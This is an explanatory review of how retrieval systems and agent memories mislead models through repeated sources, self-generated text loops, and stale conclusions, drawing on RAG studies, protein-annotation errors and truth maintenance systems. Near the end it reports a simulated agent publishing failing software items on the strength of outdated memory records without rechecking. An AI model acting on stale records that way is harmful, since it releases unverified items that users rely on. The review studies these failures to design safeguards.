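Repetition can also be useful evidence about a calculation. If three models separately add up the figures in the same forty memos and get the same total, their agreement is a good reason to trust the addition, though it gives no reason to trust the memos themselves.

### Models are persuaded by repetition

In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) tested whether models discount repeated evidence. The paper introduced GroupQA, a set of 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, with 15,058 web passages arguing one side or the other. In the main comparison, on 200 of the questions, four models received passages that opposed their initial answer. In one condition each passage came from a different document, and in the other all were paraphrases of a single document.

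In all four models, paraphrases of one document changed answers on more questions (70% to 77%) than different documents did (63% to 68%). Different documents changed more answers when there were only one or two, but paraphrases overtook them as the number grew. Asking the models to reason step by step made almost no difference.

The paraphrases may have had more chances to change an answer, because GroupQA averages fewer than five passages for each side of a question, while the test allowed up to ten paraphrases. Still, the models kept responding to paraphrases after the first, which a model that recognized repetition should not have done. The comparison is also limited because the models are old by now and had no information about where the passages came from.

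When the prompt began with one passage from each side, the models changed their answers less often and repetition had less influence. With this balanced prompt, different documents kept more of their effect on Llama 3.1 70B than paraphrases did, but paraphrases still had more effect on some smaller models. This suggests that duplicates do the most damage when the index contains nothing that contradicts them, which is likely if a model wrote them all from one source.

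Repeated text can also do harm by taking up space in the search results, before the reader model weighs any evidence. Li (2026), in *EchoSpec*, tested search agents, which decide when to search again and when to answer. Eight paraphrases of a false claim overturned 58% to 73% of the agents' previously correct answers, although the evidence for the right answer was still in the collection. The paraphrases filled the top of the results, so the agents stopped searching too soon. Once an agent had retrieved the evidence for the right answer, it rejected eight paraphrases as reliably as one.

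This finding means that the number of derived texts per source matters in practice. If the search treats every summary, proposition and question-answer pair as a separate passage, passages derived from one misread document could fill most of a reader model's prompt. In Li's tests, neither larger search budgets alone nor filtering the passages an agent had already retrieved solved the problem.

A knowledge graph can create false corroboration without any repeated passages, because several paths through it can lead back to one source. *GraphEcho* (Zhang, 2026) varied the number of paths while keeping the evidence the same. The extra paths' effect on judgment varied by model, but every untrained agent spent more of its search revisiting what it had already covered. Training the agents to avoid this reduced the repetition, but they also reached fewer distinct sources, and their accuracy on scientific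 claims fell.

Some systems record how many agents or conversations have mentioned a fact, which makes repetition an explicit signal. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (Imel, Charradi and colleagues, 2026) tested how such tags affect group decisions. Each of four agents received some facts about three options, and a separate model chose an option from notes that named the holders of each fact. In the hardest arrangement, every agent held the misleading facts, while only one agent held each useful fact. Removing or shuffling the names raised accuracy by 13 to 24 percentage points. The researchers had handed out the shared facts, so a fact with four holders had no more support than a fact with one. A memory system that strengthens an entry every time someone repeats it also treats repetition as added support, unless it checks where the repetition came from.

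### Witnesses, juries and human readers

Philosophers of testimony have long asked when agreement between witnesses should make a claim more credible, and Bara traces the formal treatment of this question to 2002 work by Olsson and by Bovens and Hartmann. A similar question applies to juries. Condorcet's jury theorem holds that a large enough jury is nearly certain to reach the right verdict by majority vote if the jurors judge independently and each is right more often than not. In 2004, Dietrich and List showed that this guarantee can fail if all the jurors rely on the same body of evidence. If that evidence is misleading, even perfectly competent jurors will be misled, and a larger jury won't help. Similarly, agreement among twelve wiki pages adds little support for a claim if they are all based on one misread source.

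People, too, treat reports that share a source as if they were independent, an error economists call *correlation neglect*. In experiments published in 2019, Enke and Zimmermann found that people systematically double count information from a common source. DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel had already shown theoretically that this error can let someone gain influence by being heard often rather than by being accurate. A technician who reads four matching passages under an AI-written answer may therefore be no better than the model at noticing that they all come from one inspector.

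### Telling models to count each source once

The obvious remedy is to tell the reader model which texts share a source and have it count each source once. GroupQA can't show whether this would work, because contested questions have no agreed answer and there is no way to know how much each passage should have changed a model's answer. Shao and colleagues avoided the problem by inventing 2,976 cases in which a program could calculate the correct probability exactly.

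In each case, a hidden fact is either true or false. Two sources provide three reports each, and each report has a 65% chance of being right. The prompt identifies the source of each report and gives all the numbers needed for the calculation. The cases differ in *dependence*, the correlation in correctness between reports from the same source.

At a dependence of 0, reports from one source make independent errors, as if three inspectors from one firm had each examined the bearing. At 1, the reports are always identical, like three copies of one note. Between 0 and 1, a second report adds some evidence, but less than an independent report would. At 0.3, for example, a second agreeing report is worth 0.53 of an independent one and the third is worth 0.18, so the three together are worth 1.70 independent reports.

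The researchers gave each case to four models, with and without an instruction to use only the earliest report from each source. The table shows how far three of the models' estimates typically were from the correct probability, in percentage points (root-mean-square error).

| Dependence | Value of three agreeing reports | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, with instruction | Claude Haiku 5.5, without | Claude Haiku 5.5, with instruction |
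|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 21 | 12 | 21 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 15 | 14 | 16 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 11 | 15 | 11 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 18 | 3 |

Without the instruction, only 3 of the 5,952 answers from Opus and Sol were off by more than a tenth of a percentage point. When given the instruction, they followed it perfectly, so they discarded good evidence whenever the later reports had something to add. The loss was largest at a dependence of 0, where following the instruction meant needlessly discarding two-thirds of the reports.

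Haiku gave three identical reports the weight of 2.9 independent ones, when the correct weight was 1. The instruction fixed this overcounting almost completely at a dependence of 1, but it made Haiku's answers worse at 0 and 0.3, where ignoring the later reports caused more error than overcounting them.

The fourth model, GPT-6 Luna, had the opposite weakness. It often repeated the starting probability from the prompt and made little use of the reports. At a dependence of 0, the instruction reduced Luna's typical error from 28 points to 25, even though Luna almost never gave the answer the instruction called for unless that answer happened to equal the starting probability. The instruction may have helped by prompting Luna to use the reports more. It had no clear effect at the other levels of dependence.

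Reasoning settings may explain part of the gap between the models, because Opus and Sol could reason before answering, while Haiku and Luna had reasoning turned off. A developer therefore has to test the model with the product's settings and prompt to know whether the instruction will help.

Shao and colleagues also tried a gentler note, which said that a copy or rewording adds nothing, but that different original reports from one source may add something. This note did almost no harm to any of the four models. But it helped Haiku much less where its error was largest, reducing its error on identical reports only from 18 points to 17.

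Real indexes are harder than these cases because nobody tells the reader model how strongly two reports depend on each other. With the exact figures, Opus and Sol both matched the exact answer in all 998 cases. When the researchers replaced the figures with a verbal description of the dependence, Opus matched it in 319 cases and Sol in 435. Some of that loss was unavoidable because the models no longer had the information needed for an exact answer.

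None of these cases includes a model-written summary. *Copies or Sources?*, an October 2026 study by Gao, Li and colleagues, comes closer. According to Shao and colleagues, it tests repeated evidence ranging from exact copies to model-written summaries, although it has no exact answer for the summaries. It also found that statements about where documents came from can make models give slightly less weight to documents that are not copies.

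Given these results, "same source" is too coarse a label for an index. A summary of the inspector's note and a second note written after the inspector checks the bearing again both come from the same inspector. For a reader model that has the first note, the summary adds nothing, while the second note adds something, though less than another inspector's would. Medical reviewers already make a similar distinction. According to *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026), the Cochrane Handbook, a standard guide to reviewing clinical evidence, tells reviewers to link all the reports of one study, treat them as a single study, and keep the useful information from each.

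## When generated text becomes the source for more generated text

Models can summarize the inspector's note about Pump 7 any number of times without changing it, but the note can lose influence if the system also stores its own answers. Suppose a technician asks why the pump was vibrating, and a model answers that the bearing had probably worn out. The technician pastes the answer into a maintenance report, which is then indexed. The next person to ask gets an answer based partly on that report and may file that answer too. After a few rounds, most of what a search returns about the vibration could come from one guess.

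Garetto, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Information Retrieval in the Age of Generative AI*, describe this loop on the web with a mathematical model. A search engine indexes web pages, a language model answers from them, and users post some of the answers as new pages. Whether good answers win depends on how well people and programs filter them along the way. If answer *c* has quality *q_c*, and the qualities add up to 1, a copy of that answer gets through a filter with probability

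r_c = (q_c + C) / Σᵢ (qᵢ + C)

where *C* measures indifference to quality. Suppose a bad answer has a quality of 0.1 and two good ones have 0.45 each. At *C* = 0, a copy of a good answer is 4.5 times as likely to get through as a copy of the bad one. At *C* = 1, it is only 1.3 times as likely. The danger is greatest on new topics, where nobody knows the qualities yet. Garetto and colleagues found in data from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, that good answers take considerable time to appear, so copies of early answers can spread before people have checked them.

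The loop resembles *model collapse*, which Shumailov and colleagues described in 2024, but model collapse requires retraining. It occurs when developers train each new model on text from the previous one. Each model learns from a finite sample, so rare words and ideas drop out. Similarly, if you roll a fair die ten times, there is a 16% chance of never rolling a 2. If you reweight the die to match ten rolls without a 2, it will never roll a 2 again.

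A retrieval loop changes only the documents, not the model's weights, so it can start with the next question. Each answer also depends on a handful of passages rather than a whole training set, which gives a single new document more influence. The loop is easier to undo in a private index, where deleting the generated documents restores the original evidence, than on the web, where nobody can delete them all.

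### Ten answers that become one

Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, simulated the loop on 1,019 questions, such as "Who are the best Twitch streamers currently?" For each question, they started with at least five web pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited. In every round, a model wrote ten answers from its current set of pages, then expanded one or more of those answers into online articles. It was instructed not to change the content. These articles, which Druck and Smith call self-authored, became evidence for later rounds.

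They ran three versions of the simulation, which differ in how quickly the articles take over. The percentages here come from adding up their published results for each version:

| Simulation | What changes in each round | Runs | Collapsed at the start | Collapsed at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace all | New articles replace every page (10 rounds) | 158 | 13% | 89% |
| Replace one | One article replaces one original page (up to 20 rounds) | 368 | 7% | 87% |
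| Search | One article joins a growing pool, and a search picks the ten best chunks (up to 30 rounds) | 1,002 | 8% | 75% |

Of the 1,528 runs, 1,216 (79.6%) ended in collapse, meaning that the ten answers had become essentially the same. For questions that compare named things, such as streamers or restaurants, all ten answers had to name exactly the same ones. For open questions such as "How can I improve my personal branding?", GPT-5.2 judged whether pairs of answers were paraphrases of each other. This test was lenient because it covered only ten of the 45 possible pairs. If five pairs differed, it would miss all five about 27% of the time.

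The search version is the most realistic because the original pages stay in the pool and compete with the articles. Some research suggests that keeping old data alongside new data in training prevents model collapse. Keeping the original pages gave much less protection here, probably because the search passed on only ten chunks at a time. Self-authored articles also made up a larger share of the search results than of the pool.

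In the replace-one version with GPT-5.2 Chat, 23% of the comparison questions had collapsed after just one article entered the set, when it made up only 10% to 20% of the pages. When articles replaced every page at once, the figure was 29%. Answers from Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also collapsed in 69% to 98% of replace-one runs, depending on the model and the type of question. When Druck and Smith added no articles, the answers varied as usual and did not collapse.

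Popularity alone didn't determine which answers survived. In the Twitch example, the streamer xQc appeared in half of the first ten answers and in every answer after five rounds, while Ninja went from frequent mentions to none. In a run on the best video games of all time, *Half-Life* appeared in every answer at the start and in none by the tenth round. When the researchers repeated the Twitch simulation nine times, different streamers survived each time.

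In these simulations, the loop therefore settled partly by chance on one of several possible answers and then repeated it, rather than simply spreading the majority view. That could matter for factual questions too, although Druck and Smith did not test them. The Pump 7 memo doesn't give a reason for the rise in vibration, so ten fresh answers might give the bearing as the cause six times, the shaft three times and a loose bolt once. A careful engineer who saw that spread would realise that the records don't establish the cause. If the system had stored one of the answers and the next ten all gave the shaft as the cause, the engineer would have no such warning.

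### Why one article has so much influence

Druck and Smith looked at which pages GPT-5.2 Chat cited right after the first article entered the set. The citation rate was 38.9% for self-authored articles, 9.4% for original pages that a detector classed as AI-generated, and 7.4% for human-written pages. The last two rates are close, so AI authorship alone made little difference.

To check whether the articles were cited more often because they were better pages, the researchers had GPT-5.2 score every page on eight qualities, including relevance, accuracy and organisation. The articles scored higher on most of them, especially on answering the question directly. But among pages with top marks for directness, organisation and relevance, the model still cited 38.2% of the self-authored articles and 13.3% of the originals. In a regression that controlled for all eight scores, self-authorship added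 26 percentage points to the citation rate, and authorship by a different AI model added nothing.

The researchers take this as a sign that models prefer their own writing, but acknowledge that they can't separate style from content. A simpler explanation may be that each article contains a complete answer to the exact question, which the model wrote from the same pages it is now comparing with the article. An ordinary web page about Twitch may cover three of the ten streamers in the model's answer, while the article covers all ten. A 1-to-5 score for directness may not capture that advantage. The researchers also found that smaller chunks, which break up the complete answer, led to less collapse. A direct test would give the model an article by another model that answers the same question, which Druck and Smith list as future work.

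An earlier study, *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024), found almost no such preference when models answered questions by choosing between their own passages and passages by others. This held even for models that favoured their own text when scoring it. Models also tended to choose true passages by others over their own false ones, particularly when they had some prior knowledge of the subject.

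The two findings can both be right, because that study used questions for which one passage was true and another false, whereas a list of the best streamers can't be true or false in that sense. If that explains the difference, a model's own text should influence it most where it can't recognise a mistake. A factory's maintenance log is closer to that case, since a model has little basis for rejecting its own earlier guess about Pump 7.

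*RAG Collapse* supports a narrower claim than its title suggests. Druck and Smith deliberately left out factual questions because answers to them should agree from the start. They measured how much the answers varied rather than whether they were true, and the articles scored the same as the originals for accuracy. The simulations also added no new human writing, and every article addressed the exact question the model would answer again. Both researchers work at Graphite, a marketing firm, and about three-quarters of the runs used comparison questions, the kind marketers care about most. These limits don't undermine the finding that answers converge, but they are reasons not to treat the 79.6% figure as a forecast for the web or a company's index.

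A company that saves its chatbot's answers as help pages comes close to the search version, since customers keep asking the same questions. Following Karpathy's advice to file good answers back into a wiki creates the same conditions, in addition to the damage that rewriting does within a single memory.

### Accuracy holds while the sources change

Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, measured accuracy using 1,000 questions with known answers from MS MARCO. They collected ten web pages for each question through Google. GPT-5-nano then wrote 20 articles per question, each combining a random selection of those pages in the style of a content farm, a site that mass-produces pages to attract search traffic. The researchers added one article per question in each round until the articles made up two-thirds of the pool.

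They compared two ways of choosing the top ten documents, BM25 word matching and ranking by a language model:

| AI-written share of the pool | Share of the top ten, BM25 | Share of citations, BM25 | Correct answers, BM25 | Share of the top ten, model ranking | Correct answers, model ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.2% | 0% | 68.4% |
| 33% | 43% | 56% | 69.5% | 45% | 70.2% |
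| 50% | 68% | 77% | 69.1% | 76% | 70.9% |
| 67% | 81% | 87% | 67.7% | 80% | 70.2% |

By the end, about four-fifths of the documents that reached the reader model were AI-written, and accuracy had barely moved. Each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the small rises and falls may be noise. Yu and colleagues call this state "deceptively healthy". A developer who tracked only answer accuracy could not tell that the evidence behind the answers had changed.

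A judge model found the correct answer in 67% of the articles, compared with 52% of the pages they replaced. Yet using the articles didn't clearly improve the reader model's answers. This would be expected if the articles only repeated information that the reader model could already find in the original pages.

Yu and colleagues describe the result as a collapse in source diversity, but they measured only how many documents a model had written. Since each article mixed several original pages, ten articles could still draw on most of the ten originals. To measure the loss of diversity, they would have to trace each article's claims back to the original pages. The experiment also covers only one round of generation, because the articles drew only on original pages, so a mistake in one article could not spread to another.

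Another test used articles meant to mislead. A model wrote attractive drafts without using the original pages, then replaced names and figures with plausible wrong ones. These articles ranked much lower. With BM25, they took up 24% of the top ten when they made up half of the pool, and 19% at the end. The model ranking excluded almost all of them. The reader model cited hardly any, and accuracy with BM25 fell from 68.2% to 65.6%. The filters that worked against these articles did nothing against fluent articles based on real pages, which are much closer to what a well-meaning company puts in its own index.

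### Three decades of copied protein labels

Both experiments lasted at most 30 simulated rounds. Biologists have a much longer record of what happens when a computer's conclusions are stored and reused. Laboratories can read a protein's sequence, its chain of building blocks, far faster than they can find out what the protein does. So when a new sequence arrives, software looks for a similar one in a database and copies its label, such as the name of the reaction the protein speeds up. Software can then copy that label from the new entry to the next similar sequence.

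Biologists had warned of this risk by 1998. *The impact of transitive annotation on the training of taxonomic classifiers* quotes Doerks and colleagues, who wrote that year that the software robots doing this work were "the only solution to cope with the flood of data" but also dangerous, because they could introduce and spread errors.

*Annotation Error in Public Databases* (Schnoes, Brown and colleagues, 2009) measured how often databases mislabel enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions. It checked 7,255 entries labelled as members of 37 enzyme families that laboratories had studied closely. In Swiss-Prot, where expert curators review each entry, the error rate was close to 0% for most families. In three databases that relied largely on automatic labels (GenBank NR, TrEMBL and KEGG), average error rates ranged from 5% to 63% across the six larger groups to which the families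 belong.

The automatic databases mostly agreed with one another. In one group, 24% of the labels in GenBank NR were wrong, as were 22% in each of TrEMBL and KEGG. The three databases shared many identical sequences with identical labels, so a biologist who looked up an enzyme in all of them might mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

About 85% of the errors in GenBank NR were labels more specific than the evidence allowed. The evidence supported placing a protein in a broad group, but the software named one particular reaction. A model makes the same kind of mistake when it attributes Pump 7's shutdown to a worn bearing.

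The error rate rose over time, from almost zero among entries submitted to GenBank NR for these families in 1993 to about 40% among those from 2005. Schnoes and colleagues also found clusters of similar proteins with the same wrong label, which had apparently spread from a single early mistake. They couldn't confirm how the labels had spread, because the database didn't record where each one came from.

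Their rates don't apply to proteins in general. They deliberately studied groups in which closely related enzymes carry out different reactions, which makes copying from a similar sequence especially risky.

Rembeza and Engqvist (2021), in *Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations uncovers misannotation*, went further by testing proteins in the laboratory. They studied one class of enzymes in the BRENDA database. BRENDA imports most of its automatic labels from UniProt, which contains both Swiss-Prot and TrEMBL. Only 17 of the 1,058 sequences in the class had experimental evidence or expert review. They made 122 of the proteins, and 65 dissolved well enough to test.

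Every known member of the class has a particular structural part. Of the 24 tested proteins with that part, 14 had the activity their label described. The 41 without it showed no activity, inconsistent activity or signs of a different function. Since 78% of the sequences in the class lacked the part, Rembeza and Engqvist concluded that at least 78% of the labels were probably wrong. Two and a half years later, the class had nearly tripled and the figure had risen to 87%. Most of the new sequences resembled the mislabelled proteins already in the class.

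Results from a later software tool support their conclusion. *Annotating the microbial dark matter with HiFi-NN* reports that the tool did not give the expected label to 86% of the 2017 sequences or 90% of the 2019 ones. But this class is an extreme case. Across all of BRENDA, Rembeza and Engqvist found that about 18% of sequences had little similarity to any tested enzyme with the same label. Those labels are doubtful, but nobody has shown that they are all wrong.

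### An error that came back as evidence

Expert review can fail to stop a loop, or even start one. *Ureidoglycolate hydrolase, amidohydrolase, lyase* (Percudani, Carnevali and Puggioni, 2013) traces a false label through 20 years of databases and papers. In 1991, researchers published the sequence of a yeast enzyme and called it ureidoglycolate hydrolase, without specifying its reaction. The next year, the body that names enzymes gave the same name to a different enzyme, which releases ammonia. In 1993, a Swiss-Prot curator added the ammonia reaction to the yeast enzyme's entry, but the yeast enzyme releases urea.

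Software copied a label with the wrong reaction to thousands of related genes. Years later, a team worked out the three-dimensional structure of the enzyme from the bacterium *E. coli*. Their paper gave the reaction listed in all the databases, although the team hadn't tested it. The databases then used that paper as evidence for the label.

Anyone who checked the entry at that point would have found a citation to a real paper that was about the right protein and stated the reaction. To find the mistake, they would have had to notice that the paper contained no experiment on the reaction and then trace where its statement came from. A maintenance report that repeats a chatbot's answer can make a guess about Pump 7 look just as well sourced.

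### Review, and models that write labels

Careful review still works much better than automatic copying, but it is slow. According to UniProt (2026), the January 2026 release contained 574,627 reviewed entries and more than 202 million unreviewed ones, so experts had reviewed less than 0.3% of the entries.

*Assessment of the impact of manual curation in BioCyc* (Caspi, Wilson-Mortier and colleagues, August 2026) reports what curators changed in ten bacterial genomes after reading the published experiments. On average, they gave 13% of the proteins a meaningfully different description, ranging from 5% to 23% by genome. Some changes only made a vague label more specific, so these percentages are not rates of confirmed error. The paper cites an earlier study that put curators' own error rate at about 1.5%. Reviewing each genome took between two weeks and three months of a person's time.

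Language models are now among the software that labels proteins. Bateman, Martin and colleagues (2024) report in *UniProt* that a model called ProtNLM had named more than 28 million proteins that previously had no name. UniProt keeps such entries in its unreviewed section.

*Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions* (de Crécy-Lagard, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compared another deep-learning system's predictions for 453 poorly understood *E. coli* proteins with the existing evidence. The researchers judged 166 predictions correct, but only three were new. The others repeated what UniProt already had or were vaguer. Another 245 (54%) conflicted with the evidence, and 42 were uncertain. The system labelled 12 proteins as histidine kinases, a common type of enzyme, although none resembled one. The researchers suggest that it defaulted to labels that were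 frequent in its training data. These proteins are among the hardest to label, so the 54% figure shouldn't be applied to ProtNLM, but the errors look much like a model's inferences filling gaps in the source.

### How far the comparison holds

The protein databases show that stored inferences can mislead specialists for decades, even when those specialists know about the risk. We can't use them to predict an error rate for a RAG index, because the copying works differently. When software copies a label from one protein to another, it makes a new claim about the second protein, and much of the error comes from that step. A model that summarises the Pump 7 memo is still writing about Pump 7. A closer parallel would be a model that records Pump 7's worn bearing as a fault in Pump 8 because the two pumps are the same make. However, a language model can distort a statement a little more with each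 rewrite, whereas a copied label keeps its wording.

A document index is easier to check than a protein database. Finding out what a protein does may take months in a laboratory, which is why few entries have experimental evidence behind them. An engineer can find out whether the memo blames the bearing by reading two sentences. Biologists also developed a remedy that takes little effort when a label is written: a short code that records the kind of evidence behind the label, such as a laboratory test or a similar sequence. Schnoes and colleagues recommended wider use of these codes in 2009, but adding a code now won't recover the source of an old label if nobody recorded it.

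## When a source is withdrawn but its conclusions stay

The yeast enzyme's label was wrong from the day the curator wrote it. A stored conclusion can also start out reasonable and go bad later, while its wording stays the same. Suppose that in May a technician at the factory files another invented note:

> Vibration sensor VS-12 has been reading high since February. Disregard its data.

The note about sensor VS-12 doesn't mention that the sensor is on Pump 7, because everyone in the workshop knows it. By May, the index also contains a model-written summary with the line "Pump 7 failed on 3 March". An agent has concluded from that line that the plant should keep a spare pump, and has saved this advice in its memory. In June, a manager asks whether Pump 7 is reliable. The search finds the summary and the advice but misses the note, and the reader model answers that the pump has a history of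 failure.

The memo never said "Pump 7 failed", but that was a fair guess while people trusted the sensor reading. Without the reading, little supports it. Other statements from the memo are still true, since the crew did shut the pump down and replace the bearing, even if the sensor was wrong. Deleting everything a model derived from the memo would remove those true statements too.

The manager asks about a pump, but the correction mentions a sensor, so a search for one is unlikely to find the other unless some stored text connects them.

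Sometimes the facts themselves change. "This program passed its security check" can be true in March and out of date in May if someone has since revoked a key the program depends on. A reviewer who compared the sentence with its source in March would have been right to approve it.

Withdrawing a whole document is easier to handle. If a journal retracts a paper, a program can find every summary and question a model wrote from it, as long as each one points to the paper. The sensor was never a document in the index, so no pointer leads to it.

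### Storing beliefs with their reasons

Computer scientists have had a method for this problem since 1979, when Jon Doyle published a *truth maintenance system*. It works alongside a program that draws conclusions, and it records the reason for each one. In the notation of Doyle (1992), in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*, a reason has the form

(I, O, c)

where *c* is the conclusion and *I* and *O* are lists of statements. The reason is valid if the system currently accepts every statement in *I* and none in *O*. The system accepts a conclusion as long as it has at least one valid reason, and drops it when the last one fails.

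Here is how the system might represent Pump 7:

| Label | Statement | Reason on record |
|---|---|---|
| R | VS-12 recorded more than 9 mm/s on 3 March | ({}, {}, R), a premise |
| F | VS-12 was faulty | None yet |
| V | Pump 7 vibrated at more than 9 mm/s | ({R}, {F}, V) |
| P | Pump 7 failed | ({V}, {}, P) |
| S | The plant should keep a spare pump | ({P}, {}, S) |

At first the system accepts R, V, P and S. The technician's note then adds F as a premise. V's only reason is valid only while the system doesn't accept F, so the system drops V, along with P and S, which depend on it. R stays because the sensor did record that figure. The technician didn't have to mention the pump, since V's reason already tied it to the sensor.

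Suppose an inspector had also measured the vibration on 3 March with a handheld meter. V would then have a second reason, and V, P and S would all remain despite the note. If the technician later finds that VS-12 was working after all, removing F restores the dropped statements without anyone working them out again.

Every chain of reasons must also end in premises and cannot be circular. In the enzyme case, databases cited a paper for a reaction that the paper had taken from the databases. A truth maintenance system that held only those two reasons would accept neither the databases' entry nor the paper's claim.

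Doyle's system has to follow the chain of reasons whenever something changes. To avoid most of that work, de Kleer (1986), in *An Assumption-based TMS*, labelled each statement with the smallest sets of assumptions from which it follows. Take three assumptions: the sensor works (A), the handheld meter works (B), and vibration above 9 mm/s means that a pump has failed (C). The labels are then

V: {A}, {B}
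P: {A, C}, {B, C}

When the sensor turns out to be faulty, the program records {A} as impossible and removes every set that contains A, leaving {B} in V's label and {B, C} in P's. Without the handheld meter, both labels would now be empty and neither statement would hold.

The labels also let an engineer compare what follows if the sensor works with what follows if it doesn't, whereas Doyle's system can hold only one consistent set of beliefs at a time. But *n* assumptions allow up to 2ⁿ combinations, and de Kleer warns that his design doesn't suit every task.

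Both systems rely on another program to supply a reason for every conclusion. A language model that writes "Pump 7 failed" in a summary gives no reason unless a developer has asked for one, and even then the reason may be incomplete.

### Whether a believer has to remember why

Philosophers have argued about whether such records are worth keeping. In his 1986 book *Change in View*, Gilbert Harman contrasted two kinds of theory about when to give up a belief. Feldman (1989), in a review of the book, summarises a *foundations* theory as one on which people must keep track of their original justifications and give up any belief that no longer has an adequate one. On a *coherence* theory, they may keep a belief until they positively believe that their reasons for it are no good.

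Harman favoured coherence. People generally can't remember why they believe what they do, and he thought they shouldn't try, because it would clutter their minds with unneeded information. A foundations theory would therefore require them to give up most of their beliefs, which he found absurd.

He also drew on experiments in which people kept beliefs after losing the evidence for them. *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975) reports two, with 204 female students in total. The students tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and received false feedback that they had done well or badly. The experimenters then explained that the feedback had been random and decided in advance. The students understood this, but those told they had done well still tended to think they were good at the task, and those told they had done badly tended to think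 they were bad at it. Observers who watched the task and overheard the explanation also kept their first impressions of the students' ability.

According to Doyle, Harman took such results to show that people don't track which beliefs justify which others, so they can't tell when new evidence undermines an old belief. Godden (2012), in *Rethinking the debriefing paradigm*, replies that even on a coherence theory, the students were irrational to keep their beliefs. The experimenters had told them the feedback was worthless, which is the kind of positive reason Harman's rule requires for giving up a belief.

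Another result from 1975 suggests that a correction can work if it addresses the conclusion as well as the evidence. Ross and colleagues found that the students' mistaken views of themselves generally disappeared when the experimenters also discussed how such impressions outlast their evidence. The technician's note about VS-12 is more like the ordinary explanation, since it discredits the data without mentioning what people had concluded from them.

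Harman's case rests largely on what people find hard. Millgram (1991), in *Harman's Hardness Arguments*, describes him as arguing that one of two methods for revising beliefs is too hard, so the other must be the rational one. This argument is weaker for a database, which keeps reasons once a program has stored them. The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors objected similarly that it is "intellectually extremely costly to keep track of the sources of beliefs" and that people rarely have to withdraw a justification. Doyle answered that Gärdenfors hadn't analyzed how much effort this takes, and that Gärdenfors's own method would probably take at least as much if it captured the same information. Doyle also pointed out that a useful computer system doesn't have to reason the way people do. People might prefer one that reasons differently if it gives them better results.

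A coherence theory doesn't remove the need for links in an index either. Harman's rule allows a reader model that has seen "Pump 7 failed" to keep relying on it if the model has seen no reason to doubt it. This works for an engineer who hears about VS-12 and remembers where the sensor is, but a reader model that never receives the sensor note can follow the rule and still give the wrong answer.

Feldman's position lies between the two theories. He no longer knew why he had first believed that Mario Cuomo was governor of New York, but he knew that his beliefs about prominent politicians were usually right, which gave him a new justification. He had no such justification for believing that next Sunday would be sunny, so that belief was unjustified without a current forecast. A developer could treat stored statements similarly. A writer model's good record may be enough to support a statement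 of when a pump was made, but a statement that the pump is safe to run needs current evidence.

### A library, a model and a revoked key

*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies truth maintenance to the memories of AI agents. The paper's agents verify software and other items before publishing them, and save effort by remembering what has already passed.

In one simulated history, a user pastes a document showing that a software library called grouse v2 depends on aspen v3, which depends on a signing key, onyx v4. The agent checks all three, and they pass. Twenty-two sessions later, the user mentions that onyx v4 has been revoked. Six sessions after that, the user asks the agent to publish grouse v2. An agent with an ordinary memory found the old record that grouse v2 had passed and, without running any checks, published the library and two other items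 whose support had failed. Each record it relied on had been accurate when the writer model stored it.

The rule for whether a version *v* passes at time *t* is

passₜ(v) = ownₜ(v) ∧ passₜ(u₁) ∧ … ∧ passₜ(uₙ)

where ∧ means "and", *u₁* to *uₙ* are the versions that *v* directly depends on, and ownₜ(v) is true if nothing has gone wrong with *v* itself. Because the rule applies to each of those versions in turn, one revoked key makes everything that depends on it fail, however many steps away.

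Wang and colleagues show why a better reader model can't solve this by itself. Suppose two memories are identical, except that one contains a record of the revoked key. When the agent asks about grouse v2, both return the same few records, none of which mentions the key. The reader model receives the same text in both cases, so it has no basis for deciding differently. Publishing is wrong where the key has been revoked, and refusing is wrong where the key is still good. The model can be right in both cases only by running the check again, which memory was supposed to make unnecessary.

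This argument applies only if the retrieved records don't mention the failed item. In the experiments, when the records didn't mention it and the agent relied on a stale record without checking, the agent published 645 of 657 failing items. When the records did mention the failed item, the agent still published 199 of 318. Retrieving the correction therefore helps, but the reader model also has to work out the chain connecting the correction to the request, and it often didn't.

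### Recording links early and using them late

In Wang and colleagues' system, Tether, the writer model records dependencies at the time of verification, in an extra field on the record. It does this because the document that lists what grouse v2 depends on is usually in the prompt when an agent verifies grouse v2, but is long gone by the time the key fails.

Before the agent reads its memory, an ordinary program follows these links through the whole store. If anything a passing item depends on, directly or through other items, has failed, the program shows the item as unsettled. It does the same if the store mentions a newer version of anything in the chain. The agent sees only that the record no longer counts as a pass, not the links or the reason, and it can run a new check.

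FALLOUT, a program built to test this, generates long conversations in which something fails and the user later asks about items that depend on it. The main test used 60 invented settings in software, research and manufacturing, with requests to publish 2,903 items. GPT-6 Luna, with reasoning turned off, wrote the memories and acted as the agent. It was told to reuse what memory established and check only the rest. The verification tool reported whether an item passed, but not why.

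They compared Tether with the same memory without links, called Flat, and with three published systems. Mem0 stores separate facts, A-Mem stores linked notes, and Graphiti builds a knowledge graph that tracks changes over time. The middle columns show the share of failing items that the agent published, by their distance from the failure:

| Memory | The failed item itself | One step downstream | Two steps | Three or more | All downstream items | Checks per item |
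|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (check everything) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Flat | 1.2% | 55.2% | 61.5% | 70.8% | 61.9% | 0.27 |
| Mem0 | 16.7% | 40.2% | 39.2% | 48.3% | 42.2% | 0.50 |
| A-Mem | 0.8% | 5.9% | 8.7% | 12.8% | 8.9% | 0.86 |
| Graphiti | 6.7% | 8.7% | 7.3% | 10.5% | 8.7% | 0.83 |
| Tether | 2.2% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.63 |

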